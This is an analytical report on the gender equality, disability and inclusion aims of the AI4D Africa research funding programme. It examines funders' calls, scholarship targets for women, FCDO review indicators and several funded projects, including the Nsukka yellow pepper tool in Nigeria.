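# AI4D Africa's gender equality and inclusion agenda in African AI research

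## What AI4D Africa promised on gender and inclusion

Artificial Intelligence for Development in Africa, or AI4D Africa, is a research funding programme that Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and the Swedish aid agency Sida launched in 2020. It pays African universities, think tanks and start-ups to build AI tools for fields such as farming and health, advise governments on AI policy, and train researchers. The funders also wanted women and marginalised groups to take part in this work and benefit from it. In the first phase, this part of the programme was called gender equality and inclusion (GEI).

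The first phase of AI4D Africa had CAD 20 million over five years. According to IDRC's *Artificial Intelligence for Development*, the funders used this money to support three policy research hubs, and they also helped establish three AI laboratories at public universities and spurred nearly 100 local innovations. The policy hubs do research and advise governments, while scholarships go to doctoral students and early-career academics. AI4D Africa also planned four innovation networks, on climate change, agriculture, education, and gender and inclusion. An innovation hub runs each network of projects, receiving a large grant and passing much of it on in smaller ones. The network on AI and gender, now called GRAIN, is based in Senegal.

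Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) then became the main funder. AI4D dates the new partnership to the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the partners announced £38 million. The UK and Canada added £20 million for the Indo-Pacific in 2024. By April 2025 the total was £63.6 million, including £53 million from the FCDO, according to *AI for Development* (2025), the FCDO's review of the first year. This second phase, called AI4D, runs until March 2029 and covers Asia as well as Africa. The FCDO counted 12 labs in 11 African countries, although those in Nigeria and Ethiopia had yet to open. The second phase also added disability to GEI, which became GEDI (gender equality, disability and inclusion).

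### What the funders asked of applicants

AI4D's early calls for proposals differed a good deal in how far they made gender equality and inclusion a condition of funding, and the first was the weakest. In September 2020, IDRC and Sida offered CAD 2.5 million for two policy research centres. The *Call for Proposals for Policy Research Centres* (2020) lists "diversity and gender equality" as one of ten suggested research themes and mentions "gender-related issues" once more in a list of desirable skills. Applicants had to show expertise in at least three themes, so a centre with no expertise in gender could still qualify.

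Two months later, AI4D (2020) made a firmer request in its call for an organisation to manage the scholarships. It asked that women make up at least half of the recipients and that their research apply an "appropriate gender lens". In its February 2021 call for university labs, AI4D (2021) went further in principle by making gender equity a component of research quality, alongside scientific rigour. It asked labs to recognise that women, girls and other marginalised groups face "persistent, structural barriers to equality". The funders warned that AI could "perpetuate or amplify" those barriers without specific steps against them.

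The most detailed promise came that April, when the funders sought a hub for the gender and inclusion network. AI4D's *Call for Expressions of Interest* (2021) offered CAD 1.2 million for up to 30 months. The hub was to select six to ten research projects, spend at least 55% of its budget on them, and "facilitate equitable engagement of women in research and leadership roles". The projects could range from correcting biased algorithms to reducing gender-based violence. IDRC's project page lists the eventual funding as CAD 973,564, just under 5% of the first phase's CAD 20 million. Gender work in the other hubs and labs would add to this amount, so it is a minimum for the programme's gender funding.

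IDRC's project page, *Artificial intelligence for gender equality and inclusion innovation research network*, gives two reasons for funding the work. The first is harm from skewed data. A model learns from past records, so if those records include few women or reflect past discrimination, the model is likely to repeat the pattern. A credit model trained mostly on loans to men, for instance, has little basis for judging women who apply. The second reason concerns who builds the systems. IDRC wanted to strengthen the capacity of AI researchers, "especially women". Outside the programme, Data2X's *Gender Data and Equitable AI* (2025) makes the same two arguments, linking biased tools both to historical data and to the scarcity of women across the AI lifecycle, from design to use.

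These reasons are separate, since a team's gender makeup doesn't determine the quality of its data. The FCDO links them by claiming that AI is more likely to give unbiased results when people with diverse perspectives shape it. That is plausible, since people tend to notice the failures that affect them, but the FCDO offers no evidence for it in the review. Counting the women who hold scholarships can test the programme's promise about who builds AI, but testing its promise about harm requires examining the systems themselves.

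The current statement covers both promises and adds disability. AI4D says gender equality and disability inclusion are "central to what responsible AI means in practice" and undertakes to "actively work against the biases and exclusions" of the technology sector. *Artificial Intelligence for Development*, AI4D's two-page summary of the programme, adds that women, people with disabilities and "other diverse communities" should have a place in decision-making. Some funding for disability inclusion has followed. IDRC's *AI4D Hub for AI and Disability Inclusion* describes a CAD 1 million project in Ghana and Kenya. A 2025 call for research on AI's economic effects in Africa, republished by ICTworks, specifies a "strong" GEDI lens, where the earlier scholarships call specified an "appropriate" one.

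### Responsive or transformative

Development agencies distinguish between gender-responsive work, which identifies and acts on the different needs of women and men, and more ambitious gender-transformative work, which tries to change the norms and power relations that cause gender inequality.

Researchers in the programme's agriculture network, for example, worked with women smallholders in Nigeria to design an AI tool to help them grow, manage and sell the Nsukka yellow pepper. The tool is responsive because it starts from what those farmers need. To be transformative, the project would also have to address an issue such as who owns the land or who keeps the income.

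A case from the British Council illustrates the second. In parts of rural Bangladesh, custom and religious expectation bar women from harvesting fish, even from their own ponds, and many women also avoid the water for fear of drowning. Equipment that let them harvest from the bank would respond to the danger, while a transformative project would try to change the rule, perhaps by working with families and religious leaders until they accepted that a woman may harvest her own fish.

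Some projects are harder to classify, such as BESHTE, a chatbot built by the University of Embu in Kenya that gives young people information about HIV in English, Swahili and the urban slang Sheng. It is meant to reduce the stigma that keeps them from testing. Although that stigma is a norm, it is hard to call the project gender-transformative, because it addresses HIV stigma among young people of both sexes and does so by providing information.

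The programme's advisers settled on the more modest term. IDRC and Sida paid three organisations to help hubs and labs with gender and inclusion: Ladysmith (a feminist research consultancy), Women at the Table (a civil society group) and Gender at Work. AI4D's *What does it take to achieve integration of gender equality and inclusion* calls them the GEI Support Team. The team produced, among other things, a set of short learning briefs for grantees. Brief 1, which AI4D lists under the names of all three organisations, sets out a "top 10" of gender equality and inclusion priorities for the programme's partners. Brief 2, *What is gender-responsive AI, and why does it matter?* (Berryhill and Mesa Vélez, 2022), aims to give an operational definition of a gender-responsive AI project that a research team could apply to its own work. It also gathers research on why gender matters in the design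 and use of algorithmic decision-making. Brief 3, *Key action areas for more gender-responsive AI* (Berryhill and Mesa Vélez, 2022), outlines areas for action so that the conversation can "move from theoretical to operational". Berryhill and Mesa Vélez describe both literature reviews as "far from comprehensive" and as a starting point for discussion.

Briefs 2 and 3 came out in 2022, after the calls for policy centres, scholarships, labs and the gender hub had all closed. Applicants in 2020 and 2021 therefore had to offer a gender lens, or a commitment to "gender-sensitive principles", before the programme had published a working definition of what it required.

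The term "gender-responsive" then spread. A+ Alliance's *The AI4D Innovation Challenge* uses it to describe a competition for hubs and labs, and Mesa Vélez's *What does it take to have gender-responsive AI-driven health research?* (2023) applies it to AI4COVID, a sister programme on the pandemic. The main wordings compare as follows.

| Document | Year | Wording on gender |
|---|---|---|
| AI4D, call for policy centres | 2020 | "gender equality", as a research theme |
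| AI4D, call for scholarships manager | 2020 | "appropriate gender lens" |
| AI4D, call for labs | 2021 | "gender-sensitive principles" |
| AI4D, call for gender hub | 2021 | "advance gender equality and inclusion" |
| Berryhill and Mesa Vélez, Brief 2 | 2022 | "gender-responsive" |
| FCDO, annual review | 2025 | "gender-sensitive", "gender-responsiveness" |
| AI4D, statement on inclusion | current | "actively work against the biases and exclusions" |

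IDRC's *Combating inequality with responsible artificial intelligence* uses the stronger word when it says that feminist thinking about AI "has the potential to be transformative". The passage is about IDRC's Feminist AI Network, a separate CAD 2 million project in Asia, the Middle East and North Africa, and Latin America. The network coordinates with AI4D Africa and has since become part of the second phase. The passage describes a potential and sets no standard for a project to meet.

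The labels may somewhat understate the programme's ambition, since telling labs to reckon with structural barriers and promising women a place in decision-making are both about power. Still, the programme's advisers wrote down "gender-responsive" as the standard for grantees, so it is fairer to judge the projects by that.

### How the money is supposed to lead to results

The FCDO's theory of change for the second phase explains how its spending should produce the results it wants. Grants pay for six kinds of output: policy skills among local researchers, evidence on AI governance, datasets, labs and networks, new AI tools, and support for expanding proven tools. These should lead governments to adopt responsible AI policies and bring useful innovations to many more people. The intended long-term impact is an "inclusive responsible AI ecosystem" that improves life for everyone, in Africa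 and beyond.

Several steps in this chain involve gender. The evidence on governance should be sensitive to gender and disability. The policies should limit harms from AI, and IDRC listed "increased social and gender inequalities" among those harms in a 2025 call for concept notes. The FCDO intends to count the people who benefit from the innovations, broken down by gender and disability.

The argument rests on ten stated assumptions, two of them about gender. One is that researchers and innovators are open to gender-sensitive approaches, though according to the FCDO's own first-year findings, grantees were most interested in GEDI training with direct technical relevance to their work. The other is that responsible and gender-sensitive research leads to more inclusive benefits from AI. Most of the case for the gender work depends on this second assumption, which could prove wrong. For example,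 developers might design a farming app with women and then find that men own most of the phones. The FCDO judged the programme on track provided that its assumptions hold, but the programme has yet to test whether gender-sensitive research leads to fairer benefits.

The UK's public aid database gives a rough indication of how high gender ranks among the programme's aims. Its entry for FCDO's *AI for Development* marks gender equality as "significant", which is a score of one on the OECD's scale from zero to two. This means that gender equality is a deliberate objective but not the main reason for the project. Zero means that the project does not target gender equality, and two, "principal", means that gender equality is the main reason for the project and that the donor would not have funded it otherwise. The entry also marks disability, biodiversity and two climate objectives as "significant".

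That score seems right for a programme that also funds air-quality sensors and mosquito classification, but it isn't demanding. Under the UK Government's *International Climate Finance ICF gender equality disability and social inclusion guidance*, the minimum standard for new climate programmes would usually amount to a one or a two. In the same database entry, the FCDO promises a "strong focus" on gender and inclusion. This is compatible with the score, but the phrase, unlike the marker, has no fixed meaning.

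### Reading funding documents as evidence

Calls, summaries and markers are good evidence of a funder's intent. They also have some influence, because applicants shape their projects to fit them. In *Funding AI for Good*, Lin, Kawakami and colleagues (2026) studied 35 such documents from 23 funders, covering about US$410 million in funding. They placed the documents' language on a spectrum from putting the technology first to balancing it with knowledge of the social problem and the people who live with it. Five of the documents concern AI4D Africa or its successor, so the study offers an outside reading of the programme's language, though the sample is small, entirely in English and not statistically representative.

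The programme falls at both ends of the spectrum that Lin and colleagues describe. They place the urge to ensure that "developing countries are not left behind in the AI revolution" at the technology-first end, because it assumes that AI's benefits will transfer. They viewed more favourably a 2022 call for AI projects on climate in Africa, which described the region's drought problem and asked applicants how they had involved the people they hoped to help. The same call left grantees to find their own money to keep their tools running after the grant.

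AI4D Africa made its strongest promise on gender in a 2022 call for AI in maternal, sexual and reproductive health, funded by IDRC and Sida. Every team had to include an expert to ensure that the project properly addressed gender equality and inclusion, and the funders encouraged teams to choose someone from a local women's rights group. Applicants also had to explain how they would consider gender in design, implementation, monitoring and results. These requirements were stricter than those in the 2020 call for policy centres.

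Lin and colleagues did not set out to trace how the wording of calls affects projects, including whether such an expert changed anything in practice. An expert might redesign the data collection or only sign a form. Funding documents may also understate the support that projects receive. None of the 35 explicitly mentions training in community engagement, yet AI4D Africa paid the GEI Support Team to work with its hubs and labs on gender and inclusion. The FCDO acknowledged in 2025 "some gaps in the translation of responsible AI principles in practical settings", and extended the support from Gender at Work and Ladysmith until at least 2026.

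## What programme records show about scholarships, grants and targets

The funders' 2020 call asked that women make up at least half of scholarship recipients. Because this target is numerical, it should be the easiest of the programme's promises on gender to check. The African Centre for Technology Studies (ACTS), an intergovernmental think tank in Nairobi, has run scholarships in both phases. It has published a good deal about the places it offered to women but much less about how many accepted them.

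### The first scholarships

ACTS opened its first call in March 2021. ACTS's *Launch of AI4D Africa Scholarship Programme* (2021) lists five categories: registered PhD students, women researchers and students from low-income countries, early career academics, postdoctoral fellows, and senior scholars. In these calls, an early career academic is someone who finished a doctorate in AI within the past few years and can supervise students.

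The second category had eight places. Four were for women, one each from southern, eastern, western and central Africa, and four were for students from low-income countries, according to Mladiinfo (2021), which reposted the call. Applicants needed a master's degree and had to do their PhD in another African country with better-equipped universities. ACTS's *AI4D PhD & Post-Doctoral Scholarship Program 2021-2024* (2021) mentions a living allowance of up to $15,000, which would have helped with the move. Still, the award lasted 30 months, which is a long time to ask anyone to spend abroad, probably more so women with young children. The condition may have put off some of the women ACTS hoped to attract.

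A second call closed in February 2022. ScholarshipSet's *ACTS AI4D Scholarships for PhD Students 2022* describes eight awards over two years for students already registered for a PhD, four for women and four for men. Including the four women's places in the other category, ACTS had reserved eight of its 16 planned PhD places for women, which matched the 50% share the funders wanted.

ACTS reserved none of the eight early career awards for women, because it expected trouble finding enough suitable candidates. Instead, it offered four postdoctoral positions for women and for candidates from disadvantaged countries. These were open to people who had finished a doctorate within the past two years, while the early career awards required applicants to have held one for three to five years. This approach seems sound, since a recent graduate with a research budget and master's students to supervise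 could later compete for more senior posts.

Published counts of award recipients differ. The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper, reported a first cohort of ten. ACTS's *The 2nd cohort of AI4D Africa scholars onboarded* puts the first cohort at 16, the second at nine and the total at 30, although 16 and nine make 25. IDRC's *Meet the AI4D Africa partners leading talent development* gives 27 PhD students and four early career academics, 31 in total. The higher totals may include PhD students whose fees came from an early career academic's award. IDRC's count includes no postdoctoral fellows, so either ACTS never filled the four positions meant partly for women or IDRC left the fellows out.

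None of these sources includes the number of women among the 31 scholars, and the figure does not appear to be public. Sixteen women would have met the funders' requirement, but without a count, people outside the programme cannot tell whether ACTS came close.

AI4D's aim of increasing francophone participation is easier to track than its gender aim. *Strengthening capacity for Africa's next generation of responsible Artificial Intelligence leaders* includes the aim of "increased gender balance and francophone participation", with no number for either. In 2021 ACTS reopened its call especially for French- and Portuguese-speaking applicants. It then published the name, university and research topic of each scholar in the second cohort. Eight of the nine were at universities in mainly French- or Portuguese-speaking countries. The list doesn't give the scholars' gender, and first names are not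 a reliable way to count the women.

### Separate calls for people with disabilities and for women

In the second phase, ACTS ran two calls. The first, for people with disabilities, closed in January 2025. According to the FCDO, it was to fund four PhD students and three early career academics. Opportunities for Africans, which reposted the call, says that ACTS would try to give women at least half of the places and that applicants needed proof of disability, such as a certificate. A PhD student could receive up to $28,000 and an early career academic up to $41,500. Seven full awards would cost $236,500, a small part of the £7.5 million that the FCDO and IDRC spent on the programme that year.

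Few women with disabilities applied, and the FCDO reports that this led to a combined evaluation for candidates with disabilities and women candidates. The change might make selection easier to run, but it can't increase the number of eligible applicants. To qualify for the PhD award, a woman with a disability had to be enrolled in an AI doctorate already, with her coursework finished and her research proposal approved. Very few people are likely to meet those conditions in any one year. The FCDO doesn't explain whether the seven places stay reserved for people with disabilities under the combined process.

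The second call, for women only, ran from 14 January to 14 March 2025. ACTS's *AI4D Scholarship Enhancing Doctoral and Early Career Research in Artificial Intelligence* sets the same academic conditions and maximum awards. The PhD award was $1,000 higher than in 2022, but the early career award fell 39% from $68,000. Most of the cut was to research infrastructure funding, which dropped from $30,000 to $10,000, and the early career award no longer paid a PhD student's fees. Women who won early career awards in 2025 therefore had less money to build a research group than the men and women who won them under the 2022 call. The disability call had the same lower ceiling, so the cut looks like a general budget decision rather than a judgement about women's research.

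ACTS's *AI4D Scholarship Recipients* (2026) covers the women who received awards. They work in Botswana, Cameroon, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal and Uganda, on subjects that include speech recognition for Dholuo and Fulfulde, maintenance of mining and oil equipment, and diagnosis of HIV and skin cancer. None of these countries is Portuguese-speaking, although ACTS had aimed for an even spread across the three language groups. The document's summary doesn't give the number of awards or applicants. It doesn't mention disability either, and there appear to be no public results for the seven places for people with disabilities.

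### Why women are scarce, and which causes a scholarship can reach

Whether scholarships are a good remedy depends on why there are so few women in AI research. The programme's fourth learning brief, *Advancing women's leadership in AI research and innovation* (Mesa Vélez and Fuentes, 2024), addresses this question. It describes the gender gap and suggests ways to increase women's "representation, leadership, and influence". Scholarships directly increase representation, but they have much less effect on leadership and influence, which depend on who gets hired, promoted and listened to. Like the earlier briefs, this one is only a starting point for discussion.

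A common explanation for the gap, known as the pipeline explanation, is that few women reach senior posts in AI because few study the subject, so if more women start, more will eventually reach the top. Some figures fit this. An opinion piece in The National (2025) puts women at 20% of new AI-related PhDs, 20% of new faculty hires and 16% of tenure-track faculty who research AI. If women's share is the same among new PhDs and new hires, most of the loss must happen before the doctorate. The lower share among existing faculty could partly reflect older hiring.

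The supply explanation does not easily account for what happens after women enter the field. Times Higher Education's *Supporting female academics in Sub-Saharan Africa to publish and lead* (2026), which draws on a project focused on Ghana, notes that women's growing participation in science and engineering research has not brought equal career advancement. People also leave for reasons unrelated to supply. In interviews by Partnership on AI, a non-profit that studies responsible AI, one participant described leaving partly because the organisation insisted on a single defined role, while another stayed because of a good manager and team. Two interviews can't show how common such reasons are, but increasing the number of graduates would not fix poor team management.

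IDRC describes a "leaky pipeline" in which women's share of science and engineering students falls from primary school to university. It blames gender bias and systemic barriers, but notes that most discussion of these causes concerns Western and Northern countries. It therefore funded 16 research projects to study the barriers in parts of Africa and Latin America, including a gender audit at a university in Zimbabwe. The causes in African AI departments are thus less settled than the global figures suggest.

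Applicants for the 2025 PhD scholarships needed an approved proposal, so the awards can help women finish a doctorate but can't increase the number who start one. In 2021, by contrast, the four places for women went to those with a master's degree who had not yet begun a PhD. The earliest-stage students the 2025 call supports are master's students. Each early career academic can pay the fees of two, but ACTS doesn't require these students to be women.

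Money can solve some of the problems that remain at this stage. The PhD award pays up to $4,000 in fees and $24,000 for research, which could help a student finish a thesis that has stalled for lack of fieldwork or computing time. The early career award may do more to help academics move into leadership, since they usually need publications and supervision experience to be promoted. ACTS also pairs each scholar with a mentor. But neither award includes a living allowance or money for childcare, and neither can change how a department hires and promotes.

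It is also hard to know how much difference the money makes, because women who have passed their coursework and defended a proposal are among the most likely to finish anyway. A fair test would measure how many scholars completed their PhDs, how long they took and whether they were still in research five years later, then compare them with applicants who narrowly missed out. Neither ACTS nor IDRC appears to have published such a comparison for the first phase, whose earliest scholars began in 2021.

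### The first-year targets

Much better data are available for the second phase. The FCDO's April 2025 review compares the programme's results with its milestones. The main figures on gender and disability are below, with women's share calculated from the FCDO's numbers.

| Indicator | Milestone | Result, March 2025 | Women's share: planned, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate and postgraduate students supported | 10 (5 women) | 19 (7 women) | 50%, 37% |
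| Policymakers included in research | 20 (5 women) | 66 (22 women) | 25%, 33% |
| Researchers and innovators trained and supported in GEDI | 85 | 85 | not reported |
| Datasets on gender | none set | 0 | not applicable |
| Datasets on disability | none set | 0 | not applicable |
| Innovations for gender, disability and inclusion | none set | 1 | not applicable |
| Students with disabilities | none set | 0 | not applicable |
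| People reached by innovations | 1,100 (550 women) | 1,100 | 50%, not reported |

The programme supported 19 students, seven women and 12 men, after planning for five of each. The FCDO rates this result as "substantially exceeded". That is true of the total, but women made up 37% of students instead of the intended half.

With so few students, the shortfall could easily be due to chance. If each place were equally likely to go to a woman or a man, women would get seven or fewer of the 19 places about 18% of the time. The FCDO's figure of 37% is also well above the 20% that The National reports as women's share of AI-related PhDs, although the FCDO's figure includes master's students and the two populations are very different. The Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine learning conference that AI4D supports, suggests that labs could aim higher. Half of the more than 600 people at its 2024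 meeting in Dakar were women.

The seven women can't have come from the women-only scholarships, because applications closed just as the reporting year ended. Those awards should raise the share of women in the following year, whatever happens elsewhere in the programme. The FCDO would have to report the women-only awards separately to show whether the university labs are getting better at recruiting women.

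A head count also doesn't show what students go on to do. Amina Salifu, a PhD student at the programme's lab in Ghana, has led a series of training sessions for women developers through the Women in Data Science Ghana Initiative, but she counts as one student in the table, the same as someone who never finishes. Completion rates and later careers would be better evidence of whether the programme is changing who builds AI, though the first year was too early to measure either.

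The result for policymakers looks better. Women made up a larger share of participants than planned, and their number was more than four times the milestone. However, the milestone was low, at one woman for every three men. The FCDO also counts "instances" of participation, so an official who joined two projects could appear twice. Taking part in research also does not show that a woman influenced the policy that followed.

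The programme exactly met its milestone of 85 people "trained and supported" in gender equality, disability and inclusion. That phrase could mean anything from a single workshop to a year of mentoring. The figure isn't broken down by gender or country, and it can't show whether anyone changed a dataset or a model afterwards.

### Missing targets and missing breakdowns

The programme set no first-year targets for the outputs closest to the problem of biased AI. It recorded no datasets on gender or disability. According to the FCDO, such datasets need dedicated investment that AI4D was still scoping. The review still gave the data work an A+ because the score depended only on the indicators that had targets. The FCDO also describes the innovations indicator as having "moderately exceeded expectations", based on one innovation, although the indicator had no target.

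These counts probably understate the programme's work on gender. It produced six datasets that year, two of them from its reproductive health hub in Latin America. One is meant to help non-experts read fetal ultrasound scans where trained sonographers are scarce. The FCDO doesn't count it as a gender dataset, though it matters a great deal to pregnant women. The review also lists 57 innovations in global health, a field that includes the programme's work on maternal and reproductive health. The zeros are better evidence that AI4D had not yet funded data specifically about gender inequality than that it had done nothing for women.

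Like the Latin American datasets, other results in the programme's records may come from outside Africa. The second phase operates in more than 36 countries, and its health networks extend to Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. The FCDO's main example of inclusion in project design is also from Latin America, where the reproductive health hub required applicants to build gender equality into their projects. The review gives no regional breakdown for the 85 people trained, so the number in Africa is unknown. The student figures are probably mostly African, because all 12 university labs are in Africa, but the FCDO doesn't confirm this.

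The FCDO counted 1,100 people reached by the programme's innovations. They had used health tools from the first phase, such as the BESHTE chatbot, which reached 500 students. The FCDO had planned to reach 550 men and 550 women, but it says a breakdown by gender and disability was not available that year, so nobody knows how many of those reached were women. Meeting the planned total is not much of an achievement either, since the FCDO was using the first year to set baselines for its outcomes.

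Beating a milestone means little if the milestone was too easy. The programme produced 19 working papers and conference proceedings against a target of ten, and the FCDO recommended setting more realistic milestones in future. Student targets could also include a minimum share of women, because a fixed number becomes less demanding whenever a lab takes on more students than planned.

### The outside evaluation and the next review

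The first phase had no published results table like this one, but IDRC commissioned the consultancy Genesis Analytics to evaluate it in early 2024, shortly before the second phase began. Only the funders' summary of the evaluation appears to be public, in the FCDO's 2025 review. The FCDO says the evaluation underscored AI4D's role as an early investor in African AI and highlighted its "commitment" to gender equality, diversity and inclusion. But the summary doesn't include the number of women who received scholarships or evidence on whether any funded tool worked equally well for women and men.

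On the evaluation's recommendation, IDRC redesigned the innovation networks to give equal weight to research and support for new tools. The FCDO also says that learning from the first phase showed a need to "expand and improve" the support on gender and inclusion, which suggests that the earlier support fell short, though the FCDO doesn't say where. Alongside its summary of the evaluation, the FCDO says that monitoring data were broken down by sex, disability and other characteristics, which seems inconsistent with the missing breakdown for the 1,100 people reached.

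A second annual review was due in 2026 and should have included the results of the disability scholarships and the first proper count of women among the people reached, but no such review appears to be public. *FCDO Promises to Halve the Digital Divide. Where Is the Money?* (Vota, 2026), published in September 2026, still cites the A+ from 2025 as the latest published review score. The figures for March 2025 therefore remain the most recent available, and they cover a year the programme spent mostly on setting up.

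## What research teams report about learning to work on gender

In the first phase, four teams spent more than two years learning to bring gender and inclusion into their AI research, and several members then wrote about the experience. Their personal accounts are more informative about how researchers' work changed than the FCDO's count of 85 people trained.

This process, which AI4D calls the Peer Learning Journey, ran from January 2022 to September 2024. The teams were HASH, a hub for maternal, sexual and reproductive health; the EduAI Hub, a group of universities working on education; Dodoma Lab in Tanzania; and AI4AFS, the agriculture and food network. The African Technology Policy Studies Network (ATPS), a research organisation in Nairobi, manages AI4AFS.

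### How the Peer Learning Journey worked

Each team began with a self-assessment called "Hearing our Stories", in which a facilitator from the GEI Support Team led short conversations about members' experiences of gender and exclusion and how these related to their work. Members also began to choose a "change project", something their team would try to do differently. They then worked on it with a mentor and met the other teams at three online workshops. At the first workshop, they looked for the root causes of the problems they had chosen, and at the second they examined how power keeps gender inequality in place. At the last, in May 2024, they took stock, and a writing coach helped them write about their experiences.

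The facilitators avoided training courses and checklists. Gilsdorf, Kelleher and colleagues (2024), in *Facilitators go on journeys, too!*, argue that these seldom lead to real change on their own and can provoke resistance. Mentors instead asked questions, such as whether a lab's engineering students could interview rural women about AI.

Gender at Work had used a similar method with IDRC programmes for nine years, but mostly in person. Online, each workshop consisted of two-hour sessions over three days, which left little time for people to get to know each other. Attendance fluctuated, and few who joined at the start stayed until the end.

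The people who wrote about the Journey in May 2024 were therefore the ones who had stayed. Their teams had also chosen to take part and been picked by the facilitators in consultation with IDRC, so they were probably more interested in gender than most teams. Neither AI4D nor the facilitators describe a comparison group of teams without this support.

### What researchers found difficult

Several participants had thought of gender mainly as a matter of numbers. Oseku (2024), who coordinates HASH, recalls that the team thought it was doing well because its lead researcher was a woman, and expected a computer scientist who was also a gender expert to cover anything else. In *Integrating Gender Equality and Social Inclusion in My AI4D Research Journey*, Monko (2024) says that her team at Dodoma Lab put gender into its proposal mainly because the funders required it. Once the project started,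 her colleagues thought about gender only in recruitment and passed any other gender work to her.

Some researchers didn't know what the funders wanted. In *I Felt A Light Shine On Me*, Iyoha-Osagie (2024) describes having to draw up a plan for the EduAI Hub without knowing what skills a "gender lens" required. She was a lawyer among computer scientists, and she became anxious and felt she was making no progress until the mentoring sessions began. Some participants were also tired of gender training. According to AI4D, earlier courses had introduced foreign concepts without giving them time to work out how these applied to their own science.

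There was also some resentment. Salifu, a biostatistician with AI4AFS, writes in *Misconceptions and divides* (2024) that she had pictured gender experts and scientists on opposite sides of a river with no bridge. She thought the experts had no idea how long it takes to develop technology and wondered when they would stop "forcing things down others' throats".

The EduAI Hub's mentor, Khanysa Mabyeka, worried about knowing too little about AI to help, but an adviser replied that expertise in AI wasn't necessary. Mesa Vélez reports a similar gap in knowledge in AI4COVID, where researchers struggled to distinguish sex from gender and social scientists struggled with AI concepts.

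Turning the ideas into working models was harder still. One participant wrote that "the translation to projects is harder" than the thinking. In the clearest example, Oseku realised that a tool for predicting miscarriages could become more accurate with data on partner violence, which ordinary clinical datasets may not include. To act on this, a team would have to collect very sensitive information safely, retrain the model and check whether its predictions improved. Oseku doesn't report such a test. The FCDO describes a miscarriage model by a student in HASH that combined social and clinical data, but doesn't say whether the data covered violence.

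### What the teams changed

HASH passed on the kind of support it had received by setting up a gender and inclusion club for its ten grantees and using quarterly meetings to ask how they were handling data collection, analysis and user testing. The EduAI Hub tried to connect developers with the students who would use their tools. While planning an online meeting for students with visual or hearing impairments, the team realised that it didn't know how to run one, so it asked its grantees how to accommodate the students. Mabyeka calls the meeting a "resounding success", but doesn't say what the developers changed afterwards.

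Dodoma Lab moved from recruiting women to encouraging girls to code, and then to training their teachers. It trained 53 science and technology teachers from 15 secondary schools to recognise gender bias in their lessons and to introduce AI. Monko reports that the teachers understood the issues better afterwards. The lab had planned to assess the effect in schools but ran out of money and time, so it is not known whether more girls became interested in AI.

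Nwakaire (2024), in *My journey integrating gender equality and social inclusion in the AI4D Research*, says that ATPS began to recruit more women and accommodate people with disabilities as staff applied what they had learned.

He also attributes the even split among AI4AFS's ten grantees, five of them led by women, to a gender plan he helped develop. Women led only 22% of the 107 expressions of interest, so roughly one in five of their teams was funded, compared with one in 17 of the rest. But Salifu presents the split as part of meeting a donor requirement, at a time when such measures still felt to her like "ticking a box". The GEI Support Team joined six months after the network's launch, so the split may be due more to the funders' requirement than to the Journey.

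### The Innovation Challenge

The GEI Support Team also ran the Gender and Inclusive AI Research and Innovation Challenge, a competition to fund research by hubs, labs and their junior researchers. AI4D's *Announcing the winners of the Gender and Inclusive AI Research and Innovation Challenge* (2024) lists eight winners, of which seven were institutions and one was a junior researcher. Hubs and labs could receive $18,000 to $25,000 each and junior researchers $5,000, so the awards came to at most $180,000.

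Dodoma Lab's teacher training was one of the winning projects. The EduAI Hub proposed a toolkit to help developers spot privacy problems that affect women in education. ACTS planned to have its scholarship holders check their own research for gender problems, using a toolbox from Women at the Table. In Ghana, the Responsible AI Lab set out to learn why Boa Me, an app for survivors of partner violence, had failed and how to improve it. One other project planned to attract women entrepreneurs to health AI, and another planned to make a film about AI with women and girls. The junior researcher, from HASH, proposed a tool to predict high blood sugar linked to an HIV drug.

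Six of the teams later discussed their work in a webinar, which A+ Alliance's *AI4D Knowledge Synthesis* summarises. The summary covers their methods, such as designing tools with users, but doesn't include measured results.

### The yellow pepper project

AI4AFS used its Challenge grant for what it calls "design by inclusion", which means that people whom developers usually overlook take part in designing and using a tool. It tried this with two of its existing projects, a cassava disease tool in Uganda and the Nsukka yellow pepper project in Nigeria.

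An association of women engineers, the University of Nigeria and a technology company ran the pepper project. The team had four women and four men, and women held the two most senior research posts. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Sustainable Production and Market Access* (Anyadike, Okechukwu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the team reviewed existing research on the crop, then surveyed 243 people in one farming community and held group discussions and interviews. Of the women interviewed, 85% had faced obstacles to acquiring land. Local custom discourages women from acquiring land, so most depend on their husbands' land. Most also had no cooperative through which to seek government funds.

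The team built three tools. The first is a camera system that runs on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, and classifies pepper plants as healthy or unhealthy. The second lets farmers switch on an irrigation system by text message, and the third is an app that connects them with agricultural advisers. At the training sessions, some farmers said they would need financial help to set up the equipment, while others accepted the idea of sharing the equipment and its cost in groups of three or four.

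It is less clear how far women shaped the original design. Anyadike and colleagues say farmers helped develop the tools, and Salifu says the project involved women from the outset. But she also says the tools in both countries were "already fairly well developed" when the design-by-inclusion work began. That work mostly changed how the teams consulted and trained farmers. Women had a separate space to talk and helped write the training on smartphones and the AI tools. Nwakaire also learned that domestic duties affected when women could meet.

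The clearest changes to the technology came in the second phase. ATPS's *From Soil to Scale* describes a solar-powered version that works without the internet and speaks the local dialect. Farmers helped label thousands of leaf images with their own names for diseases, so the model could learn to recognise "Nkeroaka", or leaf coil. Anyadike and colleagues had found that unreliable electricity and internet access put women off the technology, and solar power and offline use address those obstacles.

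The evidence that women benefited is much weaker. Anyadike and colleagues say that the women increased their cultivated area from one hectare to four during the project, but they don't say how many women did so or how the team measured it. *Enhancing Africa's agriculture and food systems through responsible and gender inclusive AI* (2025), an article by ATPS staff in a Frontiers journal, gives two different figures for farmers in general, an increase from one or two hectares to four or five and an increase of only 50%. The article also reports a 40% improvement in water efficiency and about 30% fewer pest infestations, but doesn't break these results down by sex.

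Neither publication describes a comparison group, and the women received training, help from advisers and a new cooperative called Nwanyibuihe ("woman is valuable") at the same time, so any of these could have led them to plant more. It is also unclear how women who struggle to acquire land found three more hectares, or who kept the income. The cooperative is the most transformative part of the project because it could give women bargaining power that doesn't depend on their husbands. Despite the limited evidence, the FCDO already cites the pepper project as an example of early innovations that are in testing or ready to expand.

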